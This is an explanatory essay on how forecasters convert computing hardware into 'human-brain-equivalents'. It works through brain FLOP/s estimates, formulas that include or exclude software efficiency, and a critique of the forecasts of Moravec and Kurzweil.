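# Human-brain-equivalents of computing capacity: how they are defined and whether software is counted

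## What it means to count computers in human brains

A human-brain-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity. It expresses an amount of hardware as the number of human brains it would match, much as horsepower expresses an engine's output in horses. Forecasters use it to estimate when machines could do people's mental work and how much of that work the world's computers could take on.

To express computing capacity in human brains, divide the computers' total operations per second by the number assigned to one brain. A stock of computers that performs 10^22 arithmetic operations a second counts as 10 million brains if one brain is assigned 10^15 operations a second, but as 100,000 if it is assigned 10^17. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, gives 10^15 to 10^17 as the range in the literature, chooses 10^16, and warns readers to trust any resulting count only to within a factor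 of ten.

Ten million brains' worth of hardware still needs programs that can do a brain's work. Dividing the hardware's computing capacity by a brain's doesn't establish whether such programs exist, what they cost to make or how efficiently they run. Authors answer these questions differently, and readers often can't infer the answers from the headline number.

### Operations, chips and programs

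Computing capacity is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a machine can perform per second. A floating-point operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers that the machine holds as a string of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP without the "per second" measures a total amount of work.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), measures computing capacity in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point arithmetic operations per second, but cautions that memory and the speed at which data moves matter just as much. A chip sits idle if it cannot store its data or fetch it in time. Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step because he lacked the 10,000 terabytes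 needed to store the strengths of all the connections. Carlsmith assumes enough memory and bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units busy, so his figures do not show which actual computers would suffice.

Manufacturers quote peak capacity, the rate a chip reaches when all its arithmetic units work all the time. Real workloads fall well short of it. Utilisation, written u, is the share of peak capacity that does useful work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an estimate from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, assumes a utilisation of 5% to 30% for chips that answer users' requests. Sharma already allows for the shortfall when he converts electric power into computing capacity. He assumes 10^12 FLOP per joule, against a peak of about 4 × 10^12 for Nvidia's B200 chip in 16-bit arithmetic. Multiplying his capacity figures by u would therefore apply the discount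 twice.

Capacity also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. Scientific simulations commonly use 64 bits (FP64), while AI systems can use 16, 8 or even 4. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and data traffic, so a chip that supports them can do more operations per second. A capacity in FLOP/s therefore means little unless the format is known. The same is true of estimates for the brain. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit operations would be precise enough to represent what happens at a connection between brain cells, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits. Dividing a chip's 4-bit capacity by a brain figure that assumes 8-bit operations mixes units.

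Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it once. Engineers train a modern system by running it on many examples and adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, until it performs well. They can then run the finished system as often as they like. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and needed about 10^19, a billion times as many, to train. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted this arrangement in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He described big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that fits in a robot, that would process the training data, after which each robot would receive a copy of what they had learned.

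Carlsmith counts trained models as software, alongside handwritten programs, because someone who has the chips but not the trained weights cannot use the chips to do the system's work. Software in this wide sense is everything that specifies what the hardware computes.

### Putting a brain into the same unit

Brains have no rated speed to look up, so most estimates of their speed start from anatomy. The brain contains around 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre whose branches end at synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The strength of this effect is called the synapse's weight, and learning consists at least partly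 in changes to these weights.

Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second on average, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals a second. Multiplying this by the FLOP needed to reproduce the effect of one arrival gives a figure in FLOP/s.

Each term in that product is open to dispute. Several older estimates assumed about 100 spikes a second, which some neurons do reach in bursts, but the brain's energy supply makes that unlikely as an average. According to a 2003 calculation that Carlsmith cites, even 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. The computation needed to reproduce the effect of each arriving spike is even harder to estimate. If a spike merely adds a fixed amount to the next neuron's voltage, one FLOP is enough. If the branching fibres that collect these inputs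 also compute, or if slower chemical signals and non-neuronal cells matter to thought, the estimate rises by orders of magnitude. Sharma attributes most of the hundredfold range in the literature to this choice of what to include.

Other authors start with a part of the brain whose job a program can already do, rather than with synapses. They take the amount of computing the program uses and scale it up to the whole brain. Either method gives the brain figure, B, which is the FLOP/s that an author assigns to one human brain. B need not imply that brains perform FLOP. Carlsmith, for example, estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to do the brain's tasks. His main range is 10^13 to 10^17, and he thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough if the right software exists.

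### Dates, prices and populations

Given an estimate of the brain's computing capacity, an author can ask when a single machine will match it. Moravec estimated that capacity at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The most powerful experimental supercomputers of 1998 ran at a few million MIPS, so he expected their successors to exceed the brain's capacity within about ten years.

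A date of this kind does not indicate whether anyone would use the machine to imitate a person. Moravec thought nobody would, because the computer would be rare and cost twenty million dollars, while people are plentiful and cheap. For him, the date that mattered was when a brain's worth of hardware would cost about $1,000, which he placed in the 2020s. The price of a brain's worth of hardware is therefore a separate measure, and it is just as sensitive to B. Carlsmith, writing in 2020, listed a chip with 10^14 FLOP/s at roughly $10,000. At that price, hardware for a brain of 10^15 FLOP/s costs about $100,000, and hardware for a brain of 10^17 FLOP/s costs about $10 million. The price threshold is also a choice. *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, uses the cost of running a human brain instead of Moravec's $1,000.

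The remaining quantity is a population, the number of brains in all the world's computers or in those of one company. Dividing by B gives only an amount of work, although the word "brain" may suggest a count of individuals. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, distinguishes the number of individuals that AI systems might amount to from the amount of cognitive work they do, and the two can differ greatly. In his example, one model on one cluster of chips holds the conversations of a hundred virtual friends. These are a hundred individuals if one counts by relationships, as Shiller mostly does, whatever fraction or multiple of B the cluster supplies. Sharma states that his populations are upper limits on what hardware could support and that most of the computing behind them "does nothing one would recognise as cognition".

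### Two formulas

Let C be the peak capacity of a stock of computers in FLOP/s. The hardware-only count is

N = C × u / B

With C at 10^22, u at 0.3 and B at 10^15, the stock holds 3 million brain-equivalents. The figure of 10 million given at the start is for u = 1, meaning that every operation is useful. The formula has no term for software, so the result would be the same if no software existed.

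To bring software in, let R be the runtime compute: the FLOP/s that one copy of a finished system needs in order to do a person's work at a person's speed. The efficiency of the software, s, is then B / R. AI Impacts calls software human-level when it uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does, which is the case s = 1. A clumsy program has an s below 1, and a program that beats the brain's own economy has an s above it. The software-included count is

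N = C × u × s / B = C × u / R

Suppose the only program able to do the work needs 10^16 FLOP/s. Then s is 0.1, and the stock that held 3 million brain-equivalents can run 300,000 copies of the program. If programmers later reduce R to 10^14, s rises to 10 and the same chips can run 30 million copies.

B does not appear in the right-hand form. If the author had estimated the brain at 10^17 FLOP/s, the hardware-only count would have been 30,000, but the program that needs 10^16 FLOP/s would still run in 300,000 copies. A software-included count therefore requires no neuroscience, but it does require a value for R, which depends on the particular program.

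If no program can do the work with any amount of computing, there is no R to divide by. By convention, s is then zero, which makes N zero too. The same chips therefore count as 3 million brain-equivalents under one definition and none under the other, and both counts are correct. The value of s also depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI observes that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, translates using far less text than a person would get through in thought. It also notes that people can do many tasks that AI systems of that time could not do with any amount of computing. So s could be large for translation but still zero for human work as a whole.

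The phrase "at a person's speed" also affects the count. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a published scenario of rapid AI progress, predicts that at the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to use 6% of its computing resources to run about a million copies of its best system, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. Those copies would count as about 50 million at human speed, provided that one second of their thought can replace 50 seconds of thought at human speed.

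A formula that includes software can still produce a hardware-only count. *Counting AGIs*, an essay from a course run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact, divides available compute by the compute needed to run one AGI, or C × u / R. It defines an AGI as a system that can do virtually anything a human professional can. One of its methods sets R at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, which assumes that s equals 1, so the result counts only hardware. Elsewhere the essay allows for systems that need ten, a hundred or ten thousand times as many words as a person to finish a job. The printed formula inverts this correction, so that worse software would produce a larger population, but the tables apply it correctly.

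### Four ways to treat the software

The simplest approach is to assume that the software will exist. Moravec's 100 million MIPS is an estimate for "very efficient programs" that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together, but he offered no such programs. He believed that computer power set the pace of AI research and that programs would follow the hardware. Someone who rejects that belief can accept every number in his calculation and still reject his predicted date. Whole brain emulation, the proposal to scan a particular brain and run a detailed model of it, also assumes the software, though it at least identifies the scanned brain as the source. Sharma uses the brain only as a unit of measurement and doesn't claim that a given number of FLOP/s would reproduce a mind, so the lack of software is a problem only for readers who mistake his count for such a claim.

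Alternatively, an author can count the computation needed to create the software. Carlsmith writes that training turns computation and data "into software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make", so the difficulty of making it can be measured in FLOP. His colleague Ajeya Cotra built a forecast on this idea, with brain figures as one input. On this account, s stays at zero until somebody can afford the training run. The date therefore depends on the run, and the brain figure matters mainly because it affects the run's size.

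The more computation it takes to train software relative to running it, the more copies can run on the day training ends. *Counting AGIs* starts from Epoch AI's projection that the largest possible training run in 2027 will use 3.88 × 10^27 FLOP. To finish that run in 100 days, a developer needs machines that deliver about 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. When training ends, the same machines can run about 449,000 copies at once if each copy takes 10^15 FLOP/s. Forecasters call this surplus computing capacity a hardware overhang.

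A third group of authors counts progress in software. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations, and effective compute includes this by multiplying physical capacity by the gain in efficiency since some base year, so ten times the chips and ten times the efficiency make a hundred times the effective compute. The main example is Tom Davidson's 2023 report on AI takeoff speeds, also for Open Philanthropy, in which AI systems come to do the research that improves their own software. *Counting AGIs* points out that a saving in training brings the arrival of AGI forward, but only a saving in running lowers R and enlarges the population. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed in 2024 that savings in running would roughly cancel the extra computing that ever larger models need. In Davidson's simple extrapolation for OpenAI's models, the computing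 needed per copy rose as the models grew, though more slowly than the total supply. Some advances raise R, since a model that reasons at length before answering uses more operations per task to get a better result.

Finally, an estimate can be based on software that already runs. Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy in 2025 by dividing the amount of text GPT-5 produced in a day by the amount a person gets through in a day's work. The median estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing the same computing capacity by 10^15 FLOP/s per brain gives about 100,000. Epoch AI's figure does not depend on any theory of the brain, but it holds only for tasks that GPT-5 could already perform, so the 7 million digital workers could not have taken over 7 million people's jobs.

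## Moravec: scaling up from the retina

In 1998 Moravec had programs for only one small part of the nervous system, the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He scaled up from those programs and estimated the whole brain's capacity at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second. Epoch AI, by contrast, based its count of digital workers on a program that was already doing the work.

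### From the retina to the brain

Moravec chose the retina because biologists understood it unusually well and engineers had already written programs that do similar work for robots. It holds about 100 million neurons in a sheet half a millimetre thick. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through layers of intermediate cells to about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each fibre signals whether the light in one patch of the image differs from the light beside it or from the light there a moment earlier. Moravec therefore treated the retina as a device that makes a million edge or motion detections at a time, about ten times a second.

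Robot-vision programs of the period needed about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina then takes

1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

A human brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is about 100,000 times as large as a retina, so scaling up the retina's 1,000 MIPS gives 100 million MIPS. This figure is rounded generously. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec scales by weight at 50,000 MIPS per gram, which gives 75 million MIPS for a 1,500-gram brain. He calls the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

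Moravec estimated memory separately. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, which at one byte each would hold 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for every MIPS. Computers had kept to roughly that ratio throughout their history, and he took the match as support for his figure. The support is weak, since the byte per synapse is a guess and, by his own account, computers have that ratio because people want machines that respond at a human pace.

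Moravec also checked his brain estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, but he had not measured this. If the brain estimate were ten times higher, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would fit the match equally well.

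### Turning the figure into a date

Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*, uses the same estimate for the retina but puts the brain at 10^13 operations a second, a tenth of the later figure. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explains that in 1988 he scaled by the number of neurons. He later switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. The neuron counts in his 1998 essay, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, give a ratio of only 1,000, which would put the brain at 10^12, so the 1988 calculation must have used a higher ratio.

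| Year | Basis of the estimate | Brain figure (operations per second) | Hardware he expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations in the brain | 10^12 | A million linked chips within about ten years, for a few billion dollars |
| 1988 | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10^13 | A $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030 |
| 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | A $1,000 machine in the 2020s |

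In 2004 he remembered the price in *Mind Children* as $10,000, but the book has $1,000.

To predict when computers would match the brain, Moravec plotted how much computing $1,000 had bought in each year since 1900 and extended the curve. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He estimated that the personal computers of 1999 were a million times too weak to match a brain, a gap of about 20 doublings. That gap would close in 2019 at one doubling a year, or in 2029 at one every 18 months. Because the pace had quickened in the 1990s, he could also raise his estimate of the brain's capacity tenfold without making the predicted date later.

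The $1,000 is the purchase price of a robot's computer, which AI Impacts later converted into an hourly cost. Moravec offered the figure, without deriving it, as an example of a price at which a machine would cost less than a person. It looks low, because in an exchange about the essay he put the cost of a researcher at $100,000 a year. A machine that did a researcher's job would be worth buying at a far higher price, and therefore several years earlier.

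The hardware forecasts have held up well. By 2004, Moravec could cite a $6 million cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech that ran at over 10^13 operations a second, meeting the 1988 forecast for supercomputers years early. The $10,000 chip that Carlsmith listed in 2020 provides 10^13 FLOP/s per $1,000, which met the 1988 forecast for personal computers ten years early. Its price would have had to fall another tenfold to meet the 1998 target of 10^14 for $1,000. This comparison somewhat favors the chip, since it uses the peak rate and leaves out the rest of the computer, whereas Moravec took his MIPS ratings from benchmark tests of whole machines. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, still calls the 1988 price forecast "remarkably accurate".

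### Objections to the retina method

Several readers commented on the 1998 essay, and Moravec replied. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) questioned the link between hardware and progress in AI. Anders Sandberg, who later co-authored a roadmap for whole brain emulation, objected to the scaling because the retina and the brain differ too much in structure to be compared by volume. Going by neurons, he estimated that the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. He concluded that 100 million MIPS might be too low, but his ratio implies a lower figure, 1 million to 10 million MIPS. His second calculation, based on connections between groups of neurons in the cortex, gave a higher figure, 10 billion MIPS.

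Moravec replied that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one of twice the size, so he expected computation to grow with volume. He conceded that the retina is atypical and that scaling up from it could give an estimate that is too high or too low. The retina may have evolved to fit more computation into a given volume than average brain tissue does, because vision is so important and the retina has to be thin enough to let light through. Or the rest of the brain, which doesn't have to be thin, may have evolved better designs.

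A more damaging objection is that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his longer report, Carlsmith (2020) points out that it can also anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected stimulus has failed to appear, and adapt to different lighting. Moravec had told one commentator that his estimate covered every relevant mechanism "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects". He knew about the adaptation to light, but his count of 100 instructions per detection leaves no obvious room for anticipation or for detecting missing stimuli.

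Researchers have since trained neural networks, programs made of many simple units with adjustable connections, to predict when ganglion cells will fire. From these models, Carlsmith estimates that the retina's work takes 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's figure. With Moravec's scaling factor, the whole brain would need 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith also varies the scaling factor from 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether one compares the brain and retina by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. This gives two whole-brain ranges that do not overlap, 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second from Moravec's retina figure and 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s from the neural networks.

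The higher range is also uncertain, because a network that predicts the firing of ganglion cells well need not be the program that uses the least computing, and nobody has shown that the design choices in these models are necessary. Carlsmith's numbers also depend heavily on the size of the input image and on how the models would scale up to a million ganglion cells. He treats them as weak evidence that his main range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is too low. Moravec's vision programs probably do too little of the retina's job, while the neural networks may use far more computing than the job requires. The two sets of retina estimates differ by at least four orders of magnitude, even before they are scaled up to the brain.

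### Whether software follows hardware

Moravec counts the capacity of one machine and asks when $1,000 will buy it. This count includes only hardware, although he derived the brain figure from software. The 1,000 MIPS is the computing power used to run programs that did roughly what he thought the retina does. Scaling it up to the whole brain assumes that equally efficient programs will exist for everything else the brain does, so s equals 1 throughout.

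Moravec expected those programs to arrive because he had seen AI programs improve when they got more computing power. Between 1960 and 1990, he wrote, computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the computing available to an individual AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Funding had shrunk and more research groups shared it, so they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, transcribe speech and drive vehicles across country. Chess programs were the exception before 1990. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and the programs improved steadily from beginner to world champion.

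Moravec's examples from vision are the most persuasive, because the programs already existed and were just slow. Programs that could find an object in a cluttered bin took about an hour at 10 MIPS, so a machine a thousand times faster would take about four seconds. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS and proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The same run would have taken nearly five years on one of the 1-MIPS machines of the freeze.

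John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and a founder of AI research, had used this reasoning against him two decades earlier. Moravec had made the hardware argument in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy calculated that, on Moravec's estimates, a computer of the day could fully process an image in 160,000 seconds, or about two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he lacked only speed, he should have been able to demonstrate the solution slowly. McCarthy saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, though he allowed that the shortest path to AI might include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted. His calculation leaves out that a fast computer also lets a researcher test many ideas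 in the time a slow one takes to test one.

Hanson further objected that if progress depends on the power of each researcher's computer, funders could speed it up by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations have enough computing for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers, each with a supercomputer costing $10 million a year, have it in year 14, at about half the total cost. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, which amounts to admitting that the software takes work of its own. Hanson also suspected that chess, vision and speech were a biased sample, because many researchers had avoided those fields for needing so much computing. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by lack of knowledge, where faster machines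 might not help. Moravec replied that intuition needs both fast computers and terabytes of accumulated knowledge, but he still held that computer power set the pace "under current circumstances".

Moravec projected sufficient hardware for the 2020s but expected human-level intelligence well after that. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he treated software as a separate problem and expected robots to recapitulate animal evolution, with reptile-like machines by 2010, then machines that learn like small mammals, then monkey-like ones, and human reasoning only between 2030 and 2040. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that computers running 100 trillion instructions a second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) credits him with predicting human-level AI for 2028, but the two lines that cross in that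 year on his chart show computing capacity.

The same article reports that when a journalist from *New York* magazine asked him in 2026 whether the prediction still held, he said things were more or less on track and wouldn't take much longer. Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026) reports that he has also acknowledged a mistake about the software. He had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people program for particular functions, and neural networks that develop their abilities from data surprised him. In 1998 he had thought more specialised designs "much superior" to neural networks for robots. The order of events contradicts his timetable more than it surprised him. As Gwern notes, language models now write, code and reason well, while robots remain physically incompetent.

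Capable software did follow cheap hardware, though not the kind Moravec had in mind. That is good evidence that AI needed far more computing power than McCarthy believed, but it does not show that computing power was enough. The roboticist Rodney Brooks says sixty years of research led to today's language models, during which people repeatedly declared neural networks dead while a few stubborn researchers kept working on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejects brain-based forecasts altogether.

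Moravec's $1,000 also leaves out the cost of producing the software, because he priced the computer inside each robot but not the factory computers that would train it. The same point appears in a question that GPT-5.5 Pro drafted for Gwern's list. A household could therefore afford a brain's worth of hardware years before any company could afford to train a program that makes full use of it.

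## Kurzweil: brains per thousand dollars and humanity's total computing capacity

Moravec asked when $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil asked the same question, using an estimate of the brain's capacity 200 times higher than Moravec's, and still arrived at about 2020. He also introduced a new measure, the machines' share of the combined computing capacity of all human brains and all machines. Both measures exclude software, which he forecast separately.

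### Deriving the brain figure

Kurzweil starts from the wiring of the whole brain. He takes 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 connections each and lets every connection make 200 calculations a second:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

Kurzweil uses this figure, "20 million billion", throughout the book. He calls it conservatively high and notes that other estimates are 10 to 1,000 times lower.

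Kurzweil's figure is high mostly because he counts 200 calculations a second at every connection, whether or not a spike arrives. Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, applied to the same 100 trillion connections, gives only 10^13 to 10^14 spike arrivals a second. A computer simulating a simple neural network usually does update every connection at every step, but a real neuron is silent most of the time. Kurzweil also allows only one simple calculation per connection at each step, which may make his estimate too low. His result is within Carlsmith's main range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

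Kurzweil defends his simple model of the neuron by estimating how much a person knows. An expert such as a physician or a chess grandmaster has mastered 50,000 to 100,000 "chunks" of knowledge, and he guesses that general knowledge, including common sense and physical skills, is a thousand times larger. That makes about 100 million chunks, so the brain has a million connections for each. Simulated neural networks of the 1990s could store a chunk, such as a face or the sense of a word, in about a thousand connections. He concludes that the brain has enough connections to explain human ability even if its neurons have no hidden complexity.

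This check concerns storage and has no bearing on the figure of 200 calculations a second. If a program can store knowledge in a thousandth of the connections a brain uses, software efficiency could be far above 1, and machines might match people well before they match the brain's capacity. Kurzweil leaves this possibility out of his forecasts.

### Two later revisions

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) halved the figure to 10^16 calculations a second. This time he scaled up from working models of particular brain regions, much as Moravec had done with the retina. Those models gave estimates of 10^14 to 10^15, and he chose 10^16 to be conservative. He gave a separate figure of 10^19 for emulating a particular person's personality.

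Kurzweil's 1999 book already gives the reason for the second figure when it describes two uses for a brain scan. Engineers who want to know how a region works can scan a small part of it, because the circuitry within a region is highly repetitive, and then work out its method and rebuild it more efficiently. Someone who wants to copy a person has to reproduce every connection and its chemical state, including details that nobody understands. Computers that count as a million brains at 10^16 could therefore run only a thousand emulated people at 10^19.

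By 2024 Kurzweil had lowered his estimate of the brain's computing capacity to about 10^14, the figure Moravec had reached in 1998. The total reduction is 200-fold, or between seven and eight doublings. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil says the computing a dollar buys now doubles about every sixteen months. At that pace, the lower estimate alone brings forward any projected date for brain-equivalent hardware by about ten years.

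### The price of one brain

To estimate when $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain, Kurzweil began with specialised neural-network chips. In 1997, $2,000 worth of these chips could perform about 2 billion connection calculations a second. He expected this to double every twelve months, because manufacturers were fitting more components on each chip and making the components faster. After 23 doublings, in 2020, the same money would buy that capacity. An ordinary $1,000 personal computer, which performed 150 million calculations a second in 1998, would not reach it until 2025. He preferred the earlier date because he expected most computing by then to use neural networks. Memory for 100 trillion synapses, at about ten bits each, would cost $1,000 by 2023.

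The book's contents page gives a price of $1,000 for a device that matches the brain in 2019, but the chapter itself gives $4,000. An endnote supports the chapter's figure. After 22 doublings, $2,000 buys 8 × 10^15 calculations a second, so $4,000 buys 1.6 × 10^16, which is close to one brain. By the same arithmetic, the price falls to $2,000 in 2020 and $1,000 in 2021. The contents page is therefore about two years early, which is within the "year or two" of error that Kurzweil allows.

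Both prices were far too low. At the price per FLOP/s of a $10,000 chip that Carlsmith listed in 2020, $4,000 buys 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. If one connection calculation counts as one FLOP, the forecast for $4,000 was about 500 times too high, or a few hundred times after adjusting for inflation.

Two assumptions account for nearly all of the error. The first was that computing per dollar would double every year. According to Kurzweil, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote his 2024 book as it had in 2005, after inflation, whereas yearly doubling over 18 years would have multiplied it by about 260,000. The second was that the neural-network chips of 1997 were a sound starting point, but their advantage over ordinary computers did not last. Starting instead from his personal computer of 1998 and doubling its capacity every sixteen months gives 1.4 × 10^13 calculations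 a second for $1,000 in 2020, close to the 10^13 that Carlsmith's chip gives for that money. Kurzweil was right to expect decades of steady exponential growth, but he set the rate too high.

With the lower brain figure of 10^14, the forecast is off by only about four or five years. Carlsmith's price has to fall tenfold, which takes a little over four years if computing per dollar doubles every sixteen months, so the $1,000 brain arrives around 2024 or 2025 instead of 2020. With the original figure of 2 × 10^16, it arrives in the mid-2030s.

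### The machines' share of all computing

Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 machines would hold more than 10% of the combined computing capacity of human brains and human technology. In another endnote, he estimates the capacity of human brains at 10^26 calculations per second, from 10 billion people at 10^16 each. He rounds his usual brain figure down by half and assumes more people than were alive in 2019. For machines, he starts from about 100 million computers in 1998 and expects a billion in 2019. If each of those matched one brain, together they would supply 10^25 calculations per second, a tenth of the human total.

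Software does not enter into this share. A computer that shows a screensaver all day counts in full.

About 7.7 billion people were alive in 2019. At Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second each, their brains come to 1.5 × 10^26. For machines to hold 10% of the combined total, as he predicted, they would need one ninth of that, or 1.7 × 10^25. At the price of Carlsmith's chip, this much hardware would cost $1.7 quadrillion, roughly twenty years of the world's economic output, so the world's computers cannot have come close to that capacity.

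| Brain figure | All human brains in 2019 | Machine capacity needed for a 10% share | Cost at Carlsmith's 2020 chip price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^16 (1999) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $1.7 quadrillion |
| 10^16 (2005) | 7.7 × 10^25 | 8.6 × 10^24 | $860 trillion |
| 10^14 (2024) | 7.7 × 10^23 | 8.6 × 10^22 | $8.6 trillion |

With the 2024 figure the prediction is no longer absurd, since $8.6 trillion is about a tenth of one year's output. It was probably still wrong, because most of the money people had spent on computers by 2019 went on phones and personal computers, which delivered less computing per dollar than the best chips. The last row requires 200 times less hardware than the first, although the world's machines are the same in both, so a share of this kind depends as much on the brain figure as on the number of chips.

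For 2029, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the capacity of 1,000 human brains and that machines would hold more than 99% of the combined computing capacity of humans and machines. The contents page and the chapter agree on 2029, but the predicted price is inconsistent with the chapter on 2019. That chapter prices one brain at $4,000, so if capacity per dollar doubles yearly, $1,000 would buy about 250 brains ten years later. Reaching 1,000 brains requires the contents page's 2019 price of $1,000 per brain. If capacity per dollar instead doubles every sixteen months, Carlsmith's price implies about 10^15 FLOP/s for $1,000 in 2029. That is a twentieth of a brain using the 1999 figure for a brain's capacity and about ten brains using the 2024 figure.

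The predicted shares are consistent with each other. Going from 10% to 99% takes a 900-fold increase in machine capacity, or just under ten yearly doublings. The shares also imply that machines would match humanity's total capacity around 2022. But about two years after the book came out, Kurzweil said in *The Singularity*, a talk published by the website Edge, that this would happen around 2030.

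In the same talk he said that machines already had a millionth of humanity's capacity, which would be 10^20 calculations a second. But his own figures for 1998, a hundred million computers doing 150 million calculations a second each, total only 1.5 × 10^16. That is less than one brain's capacity and about one 7-billionth of humanity's. Elsewhere he gives a ratio of roughly a million between one brain and one computer, and he may have mistakenly applied it to the whole species. If the total of 1.5 × 10^16 doubles every year, it reaches humanity's 10^26 in about 2031. The 2030 crossover is consistent with his 1998 data, but the 10% share in 2019 is too early for them.

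Kurzweil also used the total capacity of all human brains to date what he calls the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence transforms human life beyond present understanding. In 2005 he set it at 2045, estimating that the machines built in that year alone would have a billion times the capacity of all the human brains then living.

Kurzweil did recognise that computing capacity does not tell us how many persons there are. In an imagined conversation set in 2029, he talks to a woman working on a census who cannot decide how to count virtual persons, because they can merge or split into several personalities. Her own computerised companion could submit thousands of personalities if he wanted to. Shiller's example of a hundred virtual friends on one cluster of chips raises the same difficulty.

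### A separate forecast for software

Kurzweil writes that matching the brain's speed and memory will not automatically give a computer human intelligence, because the organisation and content of those resources matter just as much. He based his dates for hardware on extrapolation from decades of price records. Software had no comparable record, so he looked for a trend in brain research and proposed to take the software from the brain by reverse engineering, which means working out a product's design by examining how it is built.

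Researchers would first map the brain's wiring in three dimensions. They could freeze a brain and scan it in very thin layers, or wait until magnetic resonance scanners were sharp enough to scan a living person. They would then use samples from each region to work out how that region computes, and reproduce its method in electronics, which is about a million times faster than neurons. Because scanning depends on computing power, Kurzweil expected it to improve exponentially too.

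Kurzweil could point to some early successes in modelling parts of the brain. The company Synaptics had made a vision chip that imitated the first stages of sight in mammals. Kurzweil's *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) describes a program by Lloyd Watts that modelled about fifteen regions of the human auditory system. The program performed close to human listeners in hearing tests and could pick one voice out of background noise. By then, Kurzweil thought, few people still doubted that the hardware would arrive, and the remaining argument was about software. He called it conservative to expect a detailed model of the whole brain within 25 years, by 2027.

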